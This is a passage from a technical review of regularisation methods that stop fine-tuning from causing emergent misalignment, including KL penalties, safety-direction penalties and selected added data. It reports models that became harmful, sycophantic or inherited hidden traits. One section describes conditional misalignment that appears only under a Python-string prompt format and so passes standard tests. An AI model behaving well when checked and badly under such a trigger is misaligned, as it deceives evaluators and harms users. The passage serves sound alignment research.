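A targeted penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\Delta \cdot u)^2$, where $u$ is a vector of length one along the axis to be penalised. The solution is now

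$$\Delta = g - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(g \cdot u)\,u.$$

If $u$ is exactly the misaligned axis, $(0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0.1)$, so the model learns the whole task and keeps only a tenth of the misalignment.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the axis. Suppose their estimate is off by 30 degrees towards the task axis, so that $u \approx (0.5, 0.87)$. The pull along this axis is $g \cdot u \approx 2.37$, and the penalty removes 90% of it. The model ends up at about $(1.94, -0.84)$. It has lost more than a third of the learning and moved past its starting point on the misaligned axis. In a real model, that overcorrection might lead to refusals of harmless requests. With an error of 10 degrees, the model ends up at about $(2.76, -0.33)$.

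An error of 30 degrees in the opposite direction gives about $(2.71, 1.49)$, which is more misaligned than the model would have been with no penalty. The errors matter so much here because the pull towards the task is three times as strong as the pull towards misalignment, so a slightly tilted axis includes a large share of the task pull.

The example also assumes that the directions for learning the task and becoming misaligned are at right angles. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two Qwen2.5 models that had become more willing to fulfil harmful requests after training on harmless reasoning problems. They compared a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with one that separates refusal from compliance. In the layers they first chose to penalise, the average cosine between the two was about −0.13 after correcting for the uneven spread of the activations, where zero would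 mean no overlap. Better reasoning therefore came with a small shift away from refusal, so a penalty that prevents this shift may also hold back some of the reasoning. The overlap was much larger in the last three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where the cosine was about −0.7.

### Where to measure drift

Measuring drift on the task data is convenient because the training program already processes it, but a maths problem gives the model little opportunity to misbehave. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless compute their penalty only on the harmless reasoning examples. They argue that the penalty also protects the model on harmful requests, because LoRA adds the same matrices to the network whatever the input.

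This argument is incomplete because the matrices $B$ and $A$ are the same for every input, but their effect, $BAh$, depends on the activation $h$. An adapter could have no effect along the refusal direction on maths problems and a large effect on a request for malware. In the 7-billion-parameter model tested, the protection did carry over to harmful requests. The model fulfilled 13.3% of them before any fine-tuning, 25.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.3% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

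The alternative is to measure drift on inputs where the bad behaviour would show. A developer can use alignment data, meaning a limited set of examples of good conduct, or a fixed list of probe questions. Liu and colleagues chose probe questions. Every five training steps, their program computes the log probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, some of which express the unwanted trait. It then combines the changes into one number:

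$$m = w \cdot (\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ lists the trained model's log probabilities, averaged over the tokens of each answer, and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ lists the original model's. To find the weights $w$, the researchers run the original model under system prompts that express the trait and under neutral ones, and look for a pattern in the answers that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. This measures the trait directly, but it needs extra forward passes and covers only the traits that the probe questions test.

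Drift in output probabilities is close to the behaviour users see. Activations may show a change before it affects any answer, but only if the penalty covers the right layer and, as the probes on harmful requests showed, the right token. A penalty on the weights needs no inputs, but it is harder to tell which weight changes cause harm.

### The shape of the penalty

Once a developer can measure drift towards misalignment as a number $m$, they can penalise it in several ways. A two-sided penalty, $m^2$, discourages movement in both directions. A one-sided penalty, $\max(0, m)^2$, discourages only movement towards misalignment. A penalty with a free band, $\max(0, |m| - b)^2$, ignores drift smaller than $b$ in either direction. The table shows what each penalty adds to the loss when $b = 0.2$, before multiplication by $\lambda$.

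| Drift m | Two-sided | One-sided | Free band |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A one-sided penalty would let fine-tuning make a model safer or more truthful, whereas a two-sided one would resist that change too. But a one-sided penalty requires the developer to know which sign is harmful, and Zhu and colleagues found that this can be unclear. In their 3-billion-parameter model, some layers moved towards refusal and others towards compliance, and the average shift in the layers they first selected was close to zero even though the model became more harmful. They therefore chose a two-sided penalty for each layer.

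A one-sided penalty also can't fully correct for a badly estimated axis. In the two-dimensional example, if the axis tilts away from the task, the penalty switches off and leaves the model at $(3, 1)$ instead of making it worse. If the axis tilts towards the task, movement along it stays positive, so the penalty remains active and the result is still $(1.94, -0.84)$.

The free band is meant to tolerate small fluctuations. Liu and colleagues set its half-width to one standard error, calculated from how much the probe questions vary in their contributions to the original model's score. They compared it with an ordinary squared penalty on Qwen students whose teacher had a hidden preference for owls. Without a penalty, the students named owls as their favourite animal 15.4% of the time. The rate fell to 2.0% with the band and 2.1% with the squared penalty, so the two performed almost equally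 in this experiment.

### Random controls

If a penalty on an estimated misalignment direction reduces harmful answers, the direction may be right, or the extra term may have slowed or otherwise disturbed training. The usual control is to repeat the experiment with a random direction, keeping the penalty strength, layers and training data the same. If the random direction has no effect, adding a term of this form is not enough to explain the result.

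Penalising a random direction is a necessary control but an easy one to pass. The activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have 3,584 entries, and in a space of that size the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.017. The penalty would therefore restrain only about 0.03% of the squared length of a typical change and leave training almost untouched, whereas penalising many meaningful directions unrelated to misalignment could have a visible effect.

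Random sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness, because most of them are inactive on any given text. A better control uses directions or features that fine-tuning changes about as much as the penalised ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalising random features did not reduce misalignment, while penalising the features that shifted most gave part of the reduction they got by penalising features chosen with causal tests. Much of the change during fine-tuning evidently has little to do with misalignment.

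Liu and colleagues show how much the conclusion can depend on the control. For one control, they penalised a random direction at right angles to the owl direction. For another, they built a probe from the same prompts with the animal labels shuffled. The table gives the averages over three runs.

| Penalty | Drift along the owl direction | Preference for owls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.32 | 15.4% |
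| Owl direction | 0.005 | 2.0% |
| Random direction at right angles | 3.85 | 13.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 1.91 | 2.6% |

The shuffled probe reduced the preference almost as much as the owl penalty did, even though it left more drift along the owl direction. This may be because the shuffled probe still uses the probabilities of animal names, so it may restrain most changes in how the model answers questions about animals. If the owl penalty had been compared only with the random direction, it would have looked highly specific. The researchers accept that the specificity is clearer in the internal measurement than in the behaviour.

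### Defining misalignment

A targeted penalty needs information about which changes are harmful, and the training signal alone may not supply it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning with a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests for code. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and ask whether any method could make the wrongly accepted answers less likely without doing the same to the correct ones.

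Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. If A is correct, the method must lower the probability of B without lowering that of A. If B is correct, it must do the opposite. The verifier rewards both answers equally, so the training record is identical in the two cases and no single update can be right in both. Moya and colleagues show that, for the same reason, no regulariser that uses only the model and the verifier can be guaranteed to work, though one might still work on a particular task. With correctness labels for some of the accepted answers, they could construct a correction that reduces the errors and makes correct answers more likely, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward.

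Supervised fine-tuning leaves a similar gap. The reference model provides some information, since its behaviour was acceptable, but comparing it with the fine-tuned model does not show whether a new behaviour is a useful skill or harmful. Researchers usually fill the gap with contrasting prompts or a deliberately misaligned model.

Contrasting prompts are easy to produce, but the examples determine what counts as misalignment. Zhu and colleagues paired each of 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply as their safety direction. They acknowledge that one refusal template may not represent the variety of natural refusals. Because all the requests were harmful, the direction may also miss emergent misalignment.

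Researchers can look for whatever changed inside a misaligned model without naming every trait in advance. This is somewhat circular, because they must first produce and recognise the misalignment they want to prevent. The circularity is acceptable if one misaligned model reveals a cause that many datasets share, but the approach is less reassuring if a customer's data cause misalignment in a new way.

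Even a named trait may not give a stable target. When Liu and colleagues reworded their probe questions, the directions they found for preferring owls, tigers and whales each stayed much the same. The directions for cats agreed only partly, and those for dogs were unstable. Liu and colleagues also leave open how to handle large or unknown sets of traits, for which nobody could write the probe questions beforehand.

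## Can the penalty be aimed by choosing the data it is computed on?

A KL penalty on the task data restrains the model exactly where the developer wants it to change. The simplest way to aim the penalty is to compute it somewhere else. The model learns the task data $T$ with no restraint, and the program measures drift only on alignment data $A$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta; T) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

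If $T$ contains arithmetic with swapped signs and $A$ contains ordinary conversations, learning the new meaning of the plus sign adds to the penalty only if it changes how the model converses. The formula still treats good and bad changes alike, but it applies only to the model's behaviour on $A$, which the developer chose to protect.

A developer could also mix the alignment examples into the training set and train on their answers with the usual cross-entropy loss, which replaces the KL term with $\lambda L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta; A)$. The two terms can train the model towards different outputs. Suppose the reference model would begin a reply with "Sure" 70% of the time, "Yes" 25% and "Certainly" 5%, and the written answer begins with "Certainly". The cross-entropy loss on that token starts at 3.0 and pushes the probability of "Certainly" towards one, whereas the KL penalty starts at zero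 and rises if the model moves away from the reference probabilities.

The KL term therefore doesn't require good answers to copy. *Two to Tango* (2026), which describes a method for selecting fine-tuning examples, uses a KL term when developers have safety-related prompts but no safe replies to them. The term's gradient is zero at the original model, so the method first trains the model briefly on the task alone. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) targets the KL penalty by token instead of by dataset, giving it more weight on the tokens that matter for safety.

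### Seven methods compared

In *Selective Generalization*, a research post from July 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent misalignment with little alignment data. They kept the alignment data under a quarter of the size of the training data and left many situations out of it, as a developer would probably have to.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the alignment examples too, with or without extra weight |
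| KL penalty | Penalises changes in output probabilities on the alignment data |
| Representation constraint | Penalises the mean squared change in activations on the alignment data, averaged over the layers |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned replies |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the LoRA update onto a subspace associated with safety |
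| O-LoRA | Trains separate adapters for the two datasets and keeps them at right angles |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, adds this loss for each prompt with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when training increases the probability of the better reply, relative to the reference model, by more than it increases that of the worse one.

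In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, aiming for a model that gives such advice but behaves well on everything else. The alignment data were about 300 examples from a "helpful, honest and harmless" (HHH) dataset. GPT-4.1-nano scored the answers. The researchers counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, instead of using the usual cut-off of 30, because the original model never scored below 80.

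Most of these methods have a strength setting. The model trained at each setting is scored on its share of bad answers to medical questions and its share of aligned answers to general ones. Plotting these scores gives a trade-off curve for each method. A better method keeps a higher share of bad medical answers at any given level of general alignment.

All the methods traded task performance against general alignment. The KL penalty and DPO had the best trade-offs, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Simply mixing in alignment examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving those examples more weight raised it, but the model learned less of the task. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods plotted, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it off the plot. Results varied little between runs.

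*Selective Generalization* reports that another group independently found that a KL penalty works better than mixing on the same medical data. However, the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after minimal further training without the KL penalty. A provider would therefore have to keep the penalty on whenever a customer fine-tunes the model again.

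In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The data were harmless, but the proposed answers were always right, so there were no examples of the assistant correcting a user. The model got better at these problems and at calculating remainders, which weren't in the data. But it also became sycophantic, confirming users' false claims even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This habit spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

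The alignment data consisted of replies that correct false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. The confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. Safe LoRA did poorly again. The researchers suspect that its subspace, which comes from the difference between a base model and its chat version, captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy.

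The KL penalty did well in both experiments, so on this evidence it is the safest choice of the seven. But a careful reader could have spotted the bias in each dataset, and the researchers caution that subtler flaws may behave differently.

### Why did KL beat mixing?

Oddly, training on examples of good conduct made a model slightly less aligned. A reader of the post suspected that the source of the answers was the cause. The reader argued that if the reference model had written them, a KL penalty would amount to raising the proportion of HHH examples in the mix, and the large gap between the two methods would be hard to explain.

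The researchers replied that the answers had come from elsewhere. In their view, mixing taught the model the particular patterns of the HHH dataset, while the KL penalty on the same text kept the model close to the reference model's behaviour. They also criticised the dataset, which consists of pairs of replies, because some of the preferred replies are good only by comparison with the rejected ones. Mixing trains the model to copy such a reply, DPO uses the comparison as intended, and the KL penalty does not reward copying either reply.

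The reader's argument is nearly exact. If the reference model writes the answers, the average cross-entropy loss on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the reference model, so training cannot change it. The remaining term is a KL penalty with the reference model first, whereas the post puts the trained model first. The two orders give almost the same value when training changes the model only slightly.

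In practice, a sampled answer would still give the program one token at each position, while the KL penalty compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. With only 300 examples, that extra information could matter a good deal. The experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of badly chosen answers, and the researchers agreed that it would be worth repeating with answers from the reference model.

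In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) ran a test close to that one, though they studied the loss of refusals instead of emergent misalignment. They prompted each model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They filtered out requests that were repetitive, garbled or off-topic, and used a second model to find unsafe answers, which they revised. These examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data for five harmless tasks, such as school maths and medical exam questions. The table compares the average percentage of harmful answers after this fine-tuning with the percentage after mixing in either of two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails.

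| Model | Nothing added | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made three of the four models far more harmful, and OLMo2 became worse with both of the public datasets. Fang and colleagues blame the datasets' limited breadth and lack of rigorous checking. So the surprising result with the HHH data was not just chance in a single experiment.

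The success of the models' own data is harder to interpret, because the data included revised answers that the models had not written. Where possible, half of the added examples paired safe replies with difficult requests that the original model had answered unsafely. Before fine-tuning, 10.5% of Llama 3's answers to one set of adversarial prompts were harmful. That rate fell below 1% during maths training with the added data, an improvement that a pure KL penalty could not have produced. Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of resolving pronouns.

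### Selecting the most useful examples

Kaczér and colleagues looked for extra training examples on which a bad character performs poorly, to offset the advantage such a character has on harmful fine-tuning data. They drew these examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of mostly synthetic instructions and answers. They tested the method on the same models and harmful datasets as the KL penalty.

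The program first scores every candidate. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, it computes the average loss per token under a model $\theta$:

$$\ell_\theta = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

It does this for an aligned model and for several deliberately misaligned ones, whose losses it averages to get $\bar{\ell}_{\mathrm{mis}}$. The score is the relative gap between the two:

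$$s = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\mathrm{mis}} - \ell_{\mathrm{aligned}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

A high score means that the misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short, easy answers from dominating the ranking. For example, without $\varepsilon$, an answer with a loss of 0.02 under the aligned model and 0.08 under the misaligned ones would score 3.0, while an answer with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.8. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores become 0.5 and 0.67, so the second answer ranks higher.

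Many of the top candidates were refusals, because misaligned models often comply where an aligned model would refuse. Training on these refusals made the model give more incoherent answers to general questions. The program therefore drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a related problem, in which too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

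Finally, the program takes the highest-scoring examples that remain and spreads them evenly through the fine-tuning data. The main experiments added about 270 examples to 5,400, or 5%. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on held-out questions from the training domain. The last column uses random prompts from WildGuardMix with new answers from the original model.

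| Training data | Nothing added | Random 5% | Selected 5% | Own answers 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 0.58 / 51.69 | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 54.10 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 / 22.73 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 2.54 / 23.43 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 / 51.73 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 4.50 / 54.03 |
| Security advice | 26.25 / 16.83 | 1.38 / 17.23 | 1.26 / 18.23 | 1.63 / 17.27 |

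The selected examples cut broad misalignment by an average of 94% and left the narrow behaviour intact. After medical training, the KL penalty on the task data left a similar level of broad misalignment but removed nearly a third of the narrow behaviour. Most of the benefit came from adding ordinary good answers of any kind, since random examples cut broad misalignment by 87%.

The results for coherence were less impressive. Averaged over the four datasets, 18.1% of the answers to general questions were incoherent with nothing added, 13.4% with the selected examples and about 1% with the KL penalty. Selecting the examples does make it safer to add more data. Incoherence rose to 26.4% with 50% extra random examples but stayed at 13.4% with the same amount of selected data. Adding the original model's own answers worked as well, at 13.3%.

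The case for selection is weaker in the 32-billion-parameter model. This table shows the model's rates of broad misalignment with 5% added data, including results for a version that ranks candidates by score but keeps the refusals.

| Training data | Nothing added | Random | Score only | Score, no refusals | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.18 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
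| Legal advice | 40.83 | 3.21 | 13.77 | 4.01 | 3.75 |
| Medical advice | 35.42 | 11.33 | 16.74 | 7.89 | 11.38 |
| Security advice | 40.83 | 5.26 | 14.36 | 5.68 | 5.33 |

On the three advice datasets, ranking by score alone did worse than choosing at random, perhaps because a set full of refusals teaches the model little about answering ordinary questions well. With refusals removed, selection clearly beat random choice only on medical advice. With 50% added data, the filtered selection was ahead on all four datasets and kept broad misalignment below 0.5%. Each figure again comes from one run, so the small differences may be noise.

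The larger model's results also bear on the dispute about who should write the answers. Its own answers prevented misalignment about as well as WildGuardMix's on the three advice datasets. But they lowered incoherence to an average of 1.8%, compared with 7.4% for random WildGuardMix examples. The HHH data may therefore have done poorly in the earlier experiment more because of the quality of its replies than because another author wrote them.

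Training with selected examples interfered little with learning harmless tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.1%, 32.5% and 38.5% on the three tiers of swapped arithmetic, about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the KL penalty had prevented learning. On questions in Faroese it scored 40.3%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

For reinforcement learning, the program alternated batches of maths problems with batches of supervised examples. Accuracy was 90.7% with no added data, 91.3% with 5% and 93.7% with 20%, so interleaving need not slow reinforcement learning. Because the examples were random and the test measured only mathematical accuracy, the results are no evidence that interleaving prevents misalignment during this kind of training.

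The method needs little enough compute for a provider to use it by default. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. The provider can reuse the scores, so the main overhead is 5% more training.

### Does added data count as regularisation?

Under the definition of a regulariser as an extra term in the loss, it does. Fang and colleagues write mixing in exactly this form. If added examples make up a share $r$ of the training set, the objective is equivalent to the task loss plus the loss on the added data, multiplied by

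$$\lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the coefficient is about 0.11, and adding 5% more data to an existing dataset gives a coefficient of 0.05. When the reference model writes the answers, the added term is also a KL penalty up to a constant, so it would be arbitrary to call one method "data" and the other "regularisation".

When the answers come from another source, the penalty is no longer smallest at the original model, so it can improve or damage the model even if the task data alone would not change it. This explains both how Llama 3 became safer than it had been and how BeaverTails made the model five times as harmful as fine-tuning alone did. A developer who trusts the original model more than any available dataset has good reason to prefer a KL penalty or the model's own answers.

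### Gaps in the alignment data

Whichever term the developer chooses, it protects the model only as far as good behaviour on the alignment data carries over to other inputs. In the sycophancy experiment, alignment examples about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that subject, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal and colleagues, studied this with a toy task. A Gemma model learned to name the colour of a point from its coordinates and a trigger word from a category such as animals, foods or negative emotions. The researchers then changed the colours for words expressing positive emotions and trained the model only on those words. Accuracy on every other category fell from 100% to zero.

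When the 20 added points used a single trigger word from another category, the model usually learned that word and little else. With five words from one category, accuracy also recovered on the rest of that category and often on others. Random strings of characters, the category least like positive emotions, recovered much of their accuracy after one example word. Negative emotions were the hardest to recover, and adding them rarely helped other categories. In this toy task, then, the behaviour most at risk was the one closest in meaning to what the model was learning.

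The alignment data need to resemble the situations in which the model might misbehave, and these may differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even when 75% of the answers in a health dataset were correct, whereas 5% of general examples prevented most of it in the Qwen models. Correct health advice contains little information about how to behave when a user is bored or wants to make money.

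Sometimes the developer won't know which situations to cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, but the rate on the usual questions for emergent misalignment was below 1%.

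Mixing in aligned answers to privacy questions helped, but mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to the model's activations, which start out similar for questions about research data and app data and shift in the same way during fine-tuning. They also reduced the misalignment substantially without retraining, by putting examples of good answers to privacy questions in the prompt. A KL penalty on the general safety prompts would probably have the same weakness as mixing them in, since the model could give bad privacy advice without changing its replies to those prompts.

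A fine-tuned model can also seem aligned on standard questions but give misaligned answers when the prompt asks for a different format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat examples whose answers came from GPT-4.1. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model seemed almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. With 90% insecure code, the rate was 25.0% under that prompt and still below 0.4% without it. A 10% share of chat data was thus enough for the model to pass the standard test, and raising that share to 80% barely reduced the misalignment under the Python-string prompt.

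GPT-4.1 did worse under the coding prompt, at 31.2% with the 20% mix, even though it had written the chat answers itself. By the equivalence above, training on those answers amounted to applying a sampled KL penalty on chat prompts, with four chat examples for every piece of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues did not test an explicit KL penalty, but this result is a strong reason to expect the same weakness.

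A model can satisfy both parts of such a loss, and keep the narrow behaviour, by behaving badly when a prompt looks like the harmful data and well when it looks like the alignment data. But it may tell the two apart by a superficial feature, such as a Python string, and then show broad malice when a prompt contains that feature. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of their eight general questions in three formats but report only the combined rate, which could hide such a trigger. They suggest constructing the added examples to suit each customer's dataset as it arrives. For insecure code, the examples could include harmless questions with answers formatted as code, though Kaczér and colleagues have not tested whether this would remove the trigger.

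## Can the penalty be aimed at a direction inside the network?

A developer can choose which part of the change to penalise instead of choosing data. Suppose $\hat{v}$ is a unit vector in a direction that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, and $\Delta h$ is the change fine-tuning makes to an activation. The penalty is then $(\Delta h \cdot \hat{v})^2$. LDIFS penalises the whole squared length of $\Delta h$, but this penalty doesn't apply to changes at right angles to $\hat{v}$. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that leaves 3,583 of the 3,584 dimensions free for learning the task.

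Two methods from 2026 work roughly this way. The Safety-Direction Penalty uses a direction in the activations to preserve refusals. Corridor regularisation uses a direction in the output probabilities to stop a student model from inheriting a trait from its teacher.

### Reasoning-induced misalignment

Training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model more likely to fulfil harmful requests, an effect that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) named reasoning-induced misalignment in *When Thinking Backfires*. They fine-tuned eight open models on school maths problems with written-out solutions, and the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Mixtral's rate rose by 14 points, while the rates of four others changed by less than one point.

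In a control experiment, the models only had to copy information from the same kind of maths text. Their harmfulness did not change, so the cause seems to be the reasoning rather than the subject matter. When Yan and colleagues rewrote the solutions to include lazy reasoning habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, all eight models became more harmful. When they edited those habits out, five of the eight became less harmful than before training.

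They also found that the neurons most important for safety changed more during maths training than other neurons did. Freezing those neurons would damage reasoning, which uses many of them. A direction can sometimes separate two behaviours that share neurons. For example, if one behaviour depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and another on the difference, a penalty on changes in the difference leaves the sum free to change.

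Zhu and colleagues built the Safety-Direction Penalty on this idea. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of maths, code and general reasoning, each with a long thinking trace before the answer. They gave the models 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test. GPT-4o-mini scored the visible part of each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3%.

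### The Safety-Direction Penalty

The method first needs a direction for refusal, which comes from the 520 pairs of refusals and compliant replies described earlier. The researchers ran both conversations in each pair through the original model and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer $\ell$. The safety direction is the average difference, scaled to length one:

$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{i=1}^{520}\left(h^{(i)}_{\mathrm{refuse},\ell} - h^{(i)}_{\mathrm{comply},\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{S}_\ell = \frac{s_\ell}{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}$$

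The two conversations in a pair contain the same request, so the difference between them reflects the reply. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones would give a direction for recognising harm, which fine-tuning barely affects. After training, a probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy in both Qwen models.

During fine-tuning, the program runs each reasoning example with the LoRA adapter switched on and again with it switched off. The displacement is the difference between the two activations, measured along the safety direction:

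$$d_\ell = (h_{\theta,\ell} - h_{\theta_0,\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell$$

A negative value means that the layer has moved towards compliance, and a positive one that it has moved towards refusal. The loss adds the average squared displacement over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma\, \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

The main experiments use $\gamma = 0.5$, so a displacement of −0.1 in every chosen layer adds 0.005 to the loss, while a displacement of −7 adds 24.5. Ordinary fine-tuning displaced the 7-billion-parameter model by about −7 on harmful requests. A displacement of that size on the training examples would make the penalty far larger than a typical task loss.

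To choose the layers, the researchers looked for those that fine-tuning changes more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs in a layer and equals one when the arrangements match. For each layer they calculated

$$r = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{harmful}}}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{harmless}}}$$

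In layer 23 of the smaller model, the arrangement changed by 0.181 on harmful requests and 0.080 on harmless ones, so $r$ was about 2.3. This ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model's 36 and layers 15 to 19 of the larger model's 28, so the penalty first targeted those layers. That was enough for the larger model, but the smaller one eventually needed the penalty on layers 19 to 32.

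The table shows the final results as percentages. SafetyBench tests knowledge of safety with multiple-choice questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B original | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B fine-tuned | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
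| 3B with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B original | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B fine-tuned | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

Both safety measures returned to roughly their original levels. The clearest decline was on GPQA, where the penalised models scored 2.7 and 4.4 points below the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and also below the original models. The differences on AIME are hard to interpret because each test has only 30 problems and scores varied by several points between repeated runs.

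This is a weak test of whether the penalty permits useful learning, because ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by no more than 3.8 points on any of the reasoning tests. A penalty that prevented most of the learning could have produced similar scores.

### Compensation in the smaller model

When Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to layers 20 to 26 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the displacement in those layers fell almost to zero, but the later layers were still displaced and 18.7% of the answers were still harmful. The researchers use the term "displacement compensation" for when a model keeps or increases the displacement in layers that the penalty doesn't cover.

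The next table compares different sets of penalised layers. The last two columns describe layers 27 to 35. The averages that ignore sign are calculated from the published value for each layer.

| Penalised layers | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | Average displacement | Average ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 57.9% | −2.8 | 5.7 |
| 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% | −5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | −3.0 | 4.0 |
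| 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | +0.2 | 0.9 |

Compensation was clearest when the penalty covered only two layers. Displacement in the next five layers was 2.8 times as large as with no penalty, and every layer from 22 onwards moved towards compliance.

The evidence that the displacement moved elsewhere is weaker when seven layers are penalised. The average signed displacement in the later layers hardly changed, but the average absolute displacement fell by about 29%. The signed average also depends heavily on the last two layers, which the researchers attribute to the large scale of activations at the end of the network. It seems more accurate to say that much of the displacement remained.

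Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a shift can be carried forward from an earlier layer or arise later. In the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the shift in layers 20 to 24 seems to have been carried forward, since penalising layers 15 to 19 also reduced the average displacement there from −15.9 to −0.1. In the smaller model, the later layers were displaced about twelve times as much as layers 20 to 26, and in both directions, so correcting the earlier layers was not enough.

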